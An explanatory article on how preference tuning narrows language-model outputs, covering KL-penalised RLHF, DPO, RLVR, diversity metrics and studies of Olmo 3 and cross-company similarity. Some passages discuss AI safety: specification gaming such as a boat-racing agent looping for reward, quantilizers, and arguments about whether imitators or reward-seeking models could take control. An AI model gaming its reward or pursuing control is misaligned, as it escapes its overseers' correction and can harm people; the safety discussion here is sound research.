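# Loss of output diversity after preference tuning, and whether chat models still sample human-like behaviour

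## What does a language model sample from before and after tuning?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, the computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies that build chat assistants train the model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and produces a base model. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers train the base model on example answers, human judgements of answers and tasks with checkable results until it behaves as an assistant. The result is a tuned model, and every deployed chat model is one.

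Tuned models are more useful than base models, but several research groups have reported that a tuned model gives a narrower range of answers than the base model it came from. The literature calls this mode collapse, entropy collapse or diversity collapse. It matters in practice because, for example, simulated survey respondents need to differ in their opinions. It also matters for safety. A sample from a base model is roughly something a person might have written in that context, and most people are fairly moderate in what they do. It is much less clear whether this is still true of a sample from a tuned model and, if it isn't, what keeps the tuned model moderate.

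### Pretraining as imitation

During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Write $c$ for a context, $u$ for the text that actually followed it, $\hat p$ for the training corpus and $p_\theta(u \mid c)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $u$. Pretraining looks for the parameters that minimise

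$$\mathbb{E}_{(u,c)\sim \hat p}\left[-\log p_\theta(u \mid c)\right],$$

the model's average surprise at what people wrote next. As Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out, this is the same as minimising the KL divergence from human text to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p_\theta)$. The KL divergence between two distributions is

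$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

the average log ratio between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to an output, taken over outputs of $P$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero exactly when the two agree. The equivalence holds because the pretraining loss equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on the corpus, and no choice of parameters can change the corpus.

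So a perfectly trained model would continue any text the way the corpus does. But the corpus has many authors, and the model usually can't tell which of them it is continuing. Kang and colleagues write the human distribution as a mixture over hidden author states $z$ (who is speaking, in what mood, with what beliefs and aims):

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Sampling from a language model before tuning amounts to picking a plausible speaker and then picking something that speaker would say. Continuations of a short context vary a lot because it rules out few speakers, while a long autobiographical preamble rules out most of them.

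The argument depends on representative data, enough of it, and training that converges. Web text over-represents people who write on the web. Kang and colleagues also concede that base models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of a speaker's intentions in long conversations. Still, they tested the basic claim on seven open-weight models, each in its base and tuned versions, with dialogue from five collections. They measured how predictable real human replies were under each model and compared this with the predictability of the model's own samples. If a model has the human distribution, the two should be about equally predictable. For base models they nearly were. For tuned models, their own output was very predictable and human replies were much less so.

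Parity alone is limited evidence, because a model that gave every token the same probability would have the same surprisal on every token and pass perfectly. The result is meaningful only because base models also predict human text well.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describe the same thing in terms of the characters a model learns to simulate, which they call personas. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, for example, a model must represent what each of them wants. A base model can therefore serve as a crude assistant without further training. If the user formats the input as a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. One early attempt began the input with fourteen sample conversations.

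### Entropy, temperature and which way the divergence runs

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits it is $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$. Suppose a model asked about a film has four possible replies: "great", "fine", "too long" and "I fell asleep". If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If "great" has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.2 replies. If one reply has all the probability, the entropy is zero. In the 97% case all four replies are still possible, but ten samples would probably all be "great".

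Temperature is a setting that the user or developer chooses when sampling. It divides the log-probabilities by a number $T$, and the resulting probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the skewed case, $T = 2$ lowers the favourite from 97% to about 77% and raises the others to nearly 8% each, for an entropy of 1.15 bits. A temperature below 1 makes the favourite even more likely. No temperature changes the probabilities of the four equal replies. Temperature also never changes the order of the replies, so it can flatten a distribution but can't restore a preference that training has reversed.

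A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right.

KL divergence is not symmetric. If the equal distribution is the original and the 97/1/1/1 distribution is the narrowed one, the divergence is 1.22 nats from narrowed to original and 2.08 nats from original to narrowed. If the narrowed model drops three of the replies entirely, the first figure rises only to 1.39 nats, while the second becomes infinite. Pretraining uses the second direction, which becomes infinite when the model omits something people do write, so it pushes the model towards coverage. The penalty that developers use in post-training runs in the first direction. It becomes infinite when the tuned model produces something the original never would, but stays finite and modest when the tuned model stops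 producing something the original would.

### What post-training adds

Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good answers to a range of requests and train the model to reproduce them with the same loss as in pretraining. The model is still learning to imitate text, but from a much smaller and more uniform set, and often with the aim of giving the assistant one consistent voice.

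Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, that is higher for the answers people preferred. Developers then train the language model itself to produce answers that score well. Researchers in this field call the model's distribution over answers a policy, written $\pi$. An unrestrained policy could find answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, so, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

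$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given distance from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the four equal film replies as the reference, always giving the same reply incurs a penalty of 0.14 units of reward. In practice, the policy receives its score once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty accrues token by token as $\beta$ times the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference give to that token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that the policy may improve its reward but is penalized for making likely what was unlikely under the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives keeping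 some variety in the answers as one of the penalty's purposes.

The reference model in RLHF is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not the base model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) calls the SFT checkpoint the typical choice, and in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) the SFT model is both the reference and the starting point. The penalty for diverging from the reference is therefore zero at the first step of RLHF, however far SFT has already moved the model from human text. The penalty does nothing to restore variety that SFT removed, and it increases if the policy recovers that variety.

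Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, and by turning that solution around one can write the reward in terms of the policy and the reference. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

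where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the first likelihood ratio relative to the second. The reference is still there, inside the loss.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives RLHF and RLVR the same penalised objective, differing only in the source of the reward, and describes the algorithms used in practice as only approximating it. Some algorithms drop the penalty altogether by setting $\beta = 0$, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several 2025 works that report better performance this way.

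### Why anyone would want to stay near human behaviour

The safety argument predates chat models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried about agents that pick whichever action scores highest. If the score leaves out something the designers care about, the top action may be very bad. For example, nothing in the score would stop a program told to make money on the stock market from crashing it. Instead, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced ahead of a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, and draws at random from the few percent that score highest.

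Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule for quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the actions by score and collects them from the top until together they hold a fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution's probability, counting only part of the last action's probability if necessary. It then samples from that set in proportion to the original probabilities. At $q = 1$ it purely imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it comes to pick the highest-scoring action that the distribution contains.

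Suppose that among people seeking a refund from an airline, 60% send a polite email, 30% phone until someone gives in, 9% threaten to sue and 1% forge a doctor's letter, and that each method recovers more money than the one before. A maximizer always forges the letter. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ samples from the top 10% of this distribution, so it threatens to sue 90% of the time and forges the letter 10% of the time. It forges ten times as often as people do, the most that $q = 0.1$ allows, because a quantilizer can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. The safety guarantee comes from this cap. How well the quantilizer behaves is therefore limited by both the original distribution and $q$.

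A model fitted to human text looks like a ready-made trusted distribution. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes prompting such a model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, sampling several plans and keeping the best. With a single sample, the system is about as capable and as dangerous as a random good person, apart from the risk of drawing someone who merely thinks he is good. With many samples, it becomes more capable but strays further from what people ordinarily do. The post concludes that the gain in capability is small relative to the added danger.

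Another forum post, *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, describes a family of penalties that connects the KL penalty to the quantilizer. At one end of the family, the penalty is the average log ratio between policy and reference, which is KL divergence. At the other end, it is the log of the largest ratio, and an agent trained under that penalty behaves approximately like a quantilizer.

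*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes the strongest case that imitation is probably safe. They observe that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, and that very few who did would then let everyone die. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator is by construction a good one. Their opponents mostly fear that a goal-seeking subroutine inside the imitator could take over its output, and Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper arguing that this is implausible. But their argument covers systems trained to be indistinguishable from humans, and it does not apply as it stands to systems trained to score highly with a reward model or to pass tests.

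### Two readings of a chat model

A tuned model may still sample human-like behaviour, but from a narrower range. Marks and colleagues propose roughly this, arguing that pretraining teaches the model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, tuning mostly fixes $z$ in the notation above. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would. They are unsure how complete the account is. Kang and colleagues doubt that a tuned model still has any simple description as a mixture of human speakers.

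The other reading comes from *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which describes today's leading language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The paper calls the model that the penalty refers to the "base policy", and in practice this is usually the SFT model. On this reading, the policy optimizes for reward, and the penalty discourages it from moving far from imitating humans. How moderate the system is then depends on how strong the penalty is and which model it refers to. Cohen is an author of both papers, which don't contradict each other because one is about imitators and the other is about reward-seekers that a penalty keeps close to an imitator.

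The formula fits both readings. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the policy is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. This can be read as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence about which sort of answer the developers want, or equally as optimization with a penalty for moving away from the reference. The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. If the Assistant is a character, more training should mostly sharpen that character. If it is a constrained optimizer, more reward pressure should produce larger departures from anything a person would do, as with the boat-racing agent that Carey mentions, which circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. One commenter on the LessWrong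 copy of *The persona selection model* singled out this question of scale as especially important.

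## How much less varied are the outputs of tuned models?

Any estimate of how much tuning reduces the variety of a model's outputs depends on how researchers measure variety and what they compare the model with. Four measures are common, and they sometimes give opposite results on the same outputs.

### Measuring variety

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, averaged over the positions in a text. A low value means that there is rarely more than one likely next token, but whole answers can still differ. A model that chooses evenly between two fixed stories of 500 tokens has one bit of entropy in total, or about 0.002 bits per token, yet it produces two different stories. A model that chooses between synonyms at every step has far higher entropy and may produce the same story every time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes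 token-level prediction diversity from output diversity and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs overlap in wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is high when many of the short word sequences (n-grams) in a text also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each output against the others, so a high value means repetition. Some researchers instead count the distinct n-grams in a set of outputs and correct for length. Both methods compare only wording, so "Time is a river" and "the hours run downstream", which share no words, count as completely different despite their similar meaning.

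Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate neural network turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 for near-paraphrases. The distance is one minus the similarity, and researchers usually report its average over all pairs of answers.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Put the similarities between $n$ answers into an $n \times n$ matrix, divide by $n$, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

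$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they are all unrelated. If 12 of 16 answers are of one kind and 4 are of another, with similarity 1 within each kind and 0 between them, the only non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of the two kinds, 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.562 nats, so the score is $e^{0.562}$, or about 1.75 effective answers. An even split would give exactly 2.

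The average similarity over all pairs in this example is 0.6. If every pair of the 16 answers instead had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be the same, but the Vendi score would be about 5.4. You therefore can't use the average to distinguish a pool with two ideas from a pool with many loosely related ones. The Vendi score has a weakness too, because it depends on the embedding. If the network gave the two unrelated kinds of answer a similarity of 0.7 instead of 0, the 16 answers in the original example would score only about 1.4.

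The result also depends on whether researchers sample many answers to one prompt or one answer to each of many prompts. A model might vary little within a prompt because the prompt has one good answer. Low variety across prompts is more surprising, since it means that answers to different questions resemble each other. The meaning of the result also depends on the comparison. Comparing a tuned model with its base model measures the whole effect of post-training, while comparing it with the SFT model measures only what preference tuning added. Comparing it with people measures how human its spread is, and a model's spread can differ from people's even before tuning.

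### Before and after tuning

An early controlled study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with SFT. They trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT alone, then with RLHF starting from the SFT model, using a KL penalty weight of 0.05. They also tested best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured within-prompt variety as the variety within each set of 16, averaged over the posts, and across-prompt variety as the variety among 500 summaries, one per post.

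Kirk and colleagues found that the RLHF model's outputs for a single prompt were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in distinct n-grams and in embedding distance. Across prompts, they were slightly less varied. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from the outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF, but its outputs were about as varied across prompts as the SFT model's, or more so. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone can't explain the drop across prompts. They also raised the weight of the KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. This lowered performance, as they expected, but it also lowered variety within prompts.

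The result also held for several sizes of OPT, another model family. But in initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected the measures were at fault, since these suit outputs of about a sentence, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. The study therefore gives firm evidence only for short summaries, and it doesn't count any variety that SFT had already removed.

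*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares tuned versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, with the base model, using 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The base model had about 3.4 effective answers per prompt on the Vendi score, and the fully tuned versions had about 1.8. Variety in wording stayed level or rose. On story-writing prompts, one tuned version had a distinct n-gram score of 0.80, against 0.23 for the base model, but its embedding distance was 0.20, against 0.54. Judging by n-grams alone, a reader would conclude that tuning made the stories more varied. Part of the base model's low n-gram score may come from repetitive text, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 for a fair comparison, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model.

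West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model generated random numbers, played rock paper scissors, and played a version of hide and seek in which it picks a hiding place and an opponent searches one place per round. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move, so any preference for some moves over others lowered the model's score. A player's net score is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

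| 70-billion-parameter model | Rock paper scissors, net | Hide and seek, net |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct (Meta's own tuning) | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model came closest to random play in both games at both sizes, but still fell well short of it. Tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to human overconfidence. The base models had no consistent pattern like this.

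West and Potts had three 70-billion-parameter models, one base and two tuned, write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Annotators compared random pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with 60 comparisons in each contest. The base model's poems ranked as the most original in all four contests and the most pleasant in none. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Preference tuning trains on judgements of this kind, so the tuned models may simply have learned to write what annotators like.

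The poetry contests are small, with five poems per model in each. They also measure how much a poem differs from other models' poems, not how much one model's poems vary, so a model could do well by writing in the same unusual way every time. The base model's winning coffee poem is unusual in that it is about adenosine and neurotransmitters. The base model's poems had the worst median rank on preference, 10.5 out of 15, so some of their originality may have been oddness that people didn't enjoy. The games are better evidence of narrowing because the opponent exploited the model's actual probabilities.

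### Compared with people

Human responses are the right baseline for judging whether samples from a model look like samples from a population. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared ten open models with human participants on two tasks from cognitive science. In one, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options. Each person answered twice for each word, which makes it possible to separate variation within a person from variation between people. If one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do, the population might consist of near-copies of the same mind with some noise. If people are consistent with themselves but differ from each other, they have different associations.

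In the second task, Murthy and colleagues asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and used the answers to estimate how many distinct versions of a concept exist in the population. They tested common animals, about which people probably agree, and American politicians, about whom they probably don't.

Murthy and colleagues found that no model reached the human population's heterogeneity score of 15.82 on the colour task. On the similarity task, a few models without preference tuning reached the human level and the rest mostly fell short. Tuned models were generally no more heterogeneous than their untuned counterparts, except for the Gemma models when the researchers simulated different people by raising the temperature. Adding unrelated or shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than giving the models personas or raising the temperature did, which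 suggests that much of the added variation was noise.

Preference tuning accounts for only part of the gap in variety between these models and people. Their counterparts without preference tuning were also less varied than people, but some had already been instruction-tuned, so this is not clear evidence that pretraining fails to capture human variety.

### Similar answers from different companies' models

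Tuning could also make models from different companies resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and reports on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, were at 0.81. Two Qwen models, both from the same company, wrote an identical motto for a social media page on success and wealth.

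Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and looked at the 50 most alike. If every model had its own style, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. The researchers could not identify the cause because the companies keep most of their training details secret. They suggest shared data sources or training on text that other models wrote. Asking several companies' models for independent ideas may give less variety than a user expects.

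Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of random pairs of answers from the whole pool, which was 0.1 to 0.2. They describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the effect. Answers to unrelated questions differ in topic and vocabulary, so any sensible writer's answers to one question would look uniform by comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they paired answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

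The lowest similarities that Jiang and colleagues report between companies, around 0.71, are therefore no higher than is typical for different ideas, though the highest are clearly above that level. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some excess similarity remains after the correction, since same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' own different-idea pairs. They also point out that if the answers gave no hint of which model wrote them, a random 50 would come from about 22 models. The observed eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

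In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, answers to "Write a metaphor about time" formed two clusters on a plot, one around time as a river and one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the original answers compared time to, and found that 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used a range of rarer images. The answers look no less concentrated after this correction, though the models do sometimes produce other images. Time was also the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, by the original study's measure of variety within a model.

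Neither study has human answers to compare with, so it is still unclear how varied people would be on the same prompt. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the river in most model answers could reflect either a loss of diversity or a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

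Their newer data shows that the problem persists on this measure. They sampled 15 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 times on each of the twelve topics. The average similarity between outputs from the same model was 0.805, in line with the 2025 figures, though the prompts were different. Neither study included a base model, so the results show how similar tuned models' outputs are, but not how much of that similarity came from tuning.

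### Which differences matter to people

Giving the same answer every time is a fault when a user asks for a riddle, but not when they ask for the largest Spanish-speaking country. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) divide requests into eight types and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each, such as a different method of solution for a mathematics problem or a different point of view for a request for advice. They drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models. For questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which must be wrong. For problems with several possible methods, the general instructions did not produce different methods, but instructions that specifically asked for different methods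 produced two or three.

Any single number for the loss of variety is hard to interpret, because a fall in the Vendi score on factual questions may be an improvement, and a study that mixes factual questions with story prompts will average a gain with a loss. Jain and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which the variety that users would notice did not necessarily collapse during tuning, even though earlier work had found that token entropy fell.

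Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as meaningfully the same or different, and their majority vote was used to test the automatic measures. Vocabulary distance correlated with the human labels at 0.63 and embedding distance at 0.78 (the paper's introduction gives 0.67 and 0.81). A classifier that another group had trained to recognise distinct answers reached 0.60. Embedding distance was weakest on questions with one correct answer, at 0.43, probably because two wordings of the same fact can be far apart in the embedding and a single changed name can make an answer wrong. Language models given the definition for the relevant type of request agreed with people best, at 0.90 to 0.94.

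That last result rests on about 15 pairs per type, and it depends on language models as judges. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that such judges tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and that their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions. Their experiments also show that an embedding measure can rise much more than a count of ideas. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding measure of variety across the whole pool, but the effective number of distinct ideas, as counted by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Most of the extra variety may have been in vocabulary and phrasing, although the count is uncertain too, because the labelling model couldn't classify many of the new answers.

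Kirk and colleagues justified their measures with a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant, which found reasonable agreement between automatic diversity scores and human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the same study as grounds for scepticism. In it, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content but still did worse than human raters, and it deteriorated on texts where variation in wording no longer indicated variation in content. Both readings are fair, because the measures are good enough to detect a drop as large as the one in Olmo 3 but too crude to settle whether two companies' models with an average similarity of 0.75 produce the same ideas. Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In the study by Jain and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another on about 90% of labels overall but on only 74% for creative writing.

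## Where in training is the variety lost, and how much of it was only errors?

RLHF was the first stage of post-training that people widely blamed for the loss of variety, but the blame was based on a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one model.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In November 2022 a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post comparing OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% probability on a single next token. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave much more probability to 97 than to any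 other number.

To test whether tuning just lowers the effective temperature, janus raised the sampling temperature. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense before the model had moved far from its template. In a second test, janus edited replies partway through and let the model continue. It usually returned to the same ending, in one case word for word. The base model had no endings like this, even at low temperatures.

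The post's title originally named RLHF as the cause, but text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. According to comments under janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI's documentation describes the model's training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. However, Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few base models. If some of those were RLHF models, supervised fine-tuning on their answers may have reproduced a loss of variety caused by RLHF.

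A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF from the same base model, and found that it did not favour 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models, although the entropies are known only within a range because OpenAI's interface didn't return the probability of every token. The reply also re-examined a story that janus had found suspicious, in which a chatbot's lawyer kept walking out just as the plot got going. An untuned davinci model ended the story this way in six of ten attempts, but these were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

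The reply's explanation was that RLHF includes a KL penalty that keeps the model's entropy close to the base model's, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. But the penalty is usually measured against the SFT model, which may already have lost variety.

Commenters objected to the measurements. One pointed out that next-token entropy could fail to detect collapse in a model that ends every story at a wedding party. He also found that text-davinci-003 was much more likely than text-davinci-002 to write the same kind of poem whatever he asked for. The reply's author agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure, and added a note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed an RLHF model with lower entropy. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the matter, because the company had not published the training data or the models from each intermediate stage.

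### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

Later studies blamed different training stages for the loss of diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step for the loss on creative tasks (*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*), Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) blamed DPO for the loss in story-writing (*Mind the Gap*), and Dang and colleagues (2025) blamed SFT for the loss on reasoning problems (*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*). Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method, and that earlier work had not separated the two.

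They could test this because the developers of Olmo 3 published the training data and the model after every stage. The test compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. Their SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three generations of GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR.

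Karouzos and colleagues measured the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much that distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

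SFT caused most of the loss in Think, while SFT and DPO both contributed in Instruct. However, the developers trained Instruct from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT therefore raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%, and DPO then removed most of that gain. The small DPO effect in Think doesn't show that DPO preserves variety, since there was little left to remove.

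The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K's school-level maths word problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 points and RLVR then lowered it by 37. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, DPO lowered variety by 53 points. A single benchmark therefore cannot show either method's general effect on variety.

RLVR in Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, yet the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, which is evidence against the claim that training on reward always narrows a model's answers. They may have stayed varied because they learned little. On GSM8K they answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. But one RL-Zero model that its developers trained for longer on code went from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and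 its answers there were still more varied than the base model's. The kind of reward also mattered somewhat, as the model rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99% of the variety and the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

These results come from small models in one family, with one order of training stages and one temperature, 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues also tried the base model, but not the tuned models, at 1.0. Its embedding distance was about 14% higher there (0.368 against 0.323), a much smaller difference than the loss during tuning. We can't conclude from this study that a model a hundred times larger, tuned by its developers on mostly private data, loses its variety at the same stages.

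### What the fine-tuning data contribute

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss in Think to its two teachers. If two related models wrote all the examples, the examples are much alike, and a model that learns to imitate them well will have little variety in its output too. They advise developers who care about variety to use many teachers.

This is plausible, but the paper didn't test it directly, which would require training the same model several times with different numbers of teachers. Think and Instruct differ in more than their teachers, since the Instruct data leave out the reasoning traces and include examples of calling software tools, and the two models started SFT from different points. The paper also describes Think's larger loss as uniform across all 15 tasks, but its breakdown shows Instruct losing more after SFT on two of them. The finished models ended up at about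 the same level of variety, so in this study the data seem to have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost.

Better evidence that SFT isn't inherently narrowing comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

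$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

The collision probability for four equally likely replies about a film is 0.25. If one reply has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.94. Dividing the model's collision probability by the target population's gives a ratio $R$, which is 1 if the model is exactly as varied as the people it should resemble. If the model gives one reply 97% of the time and the population splits evenly, $R \approx 3.8$, and the model offers about a quarter as many effective choices as the population. If the model splits evenly and 97% of people agree, $R \approx 0.27$, and the model is too varied, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

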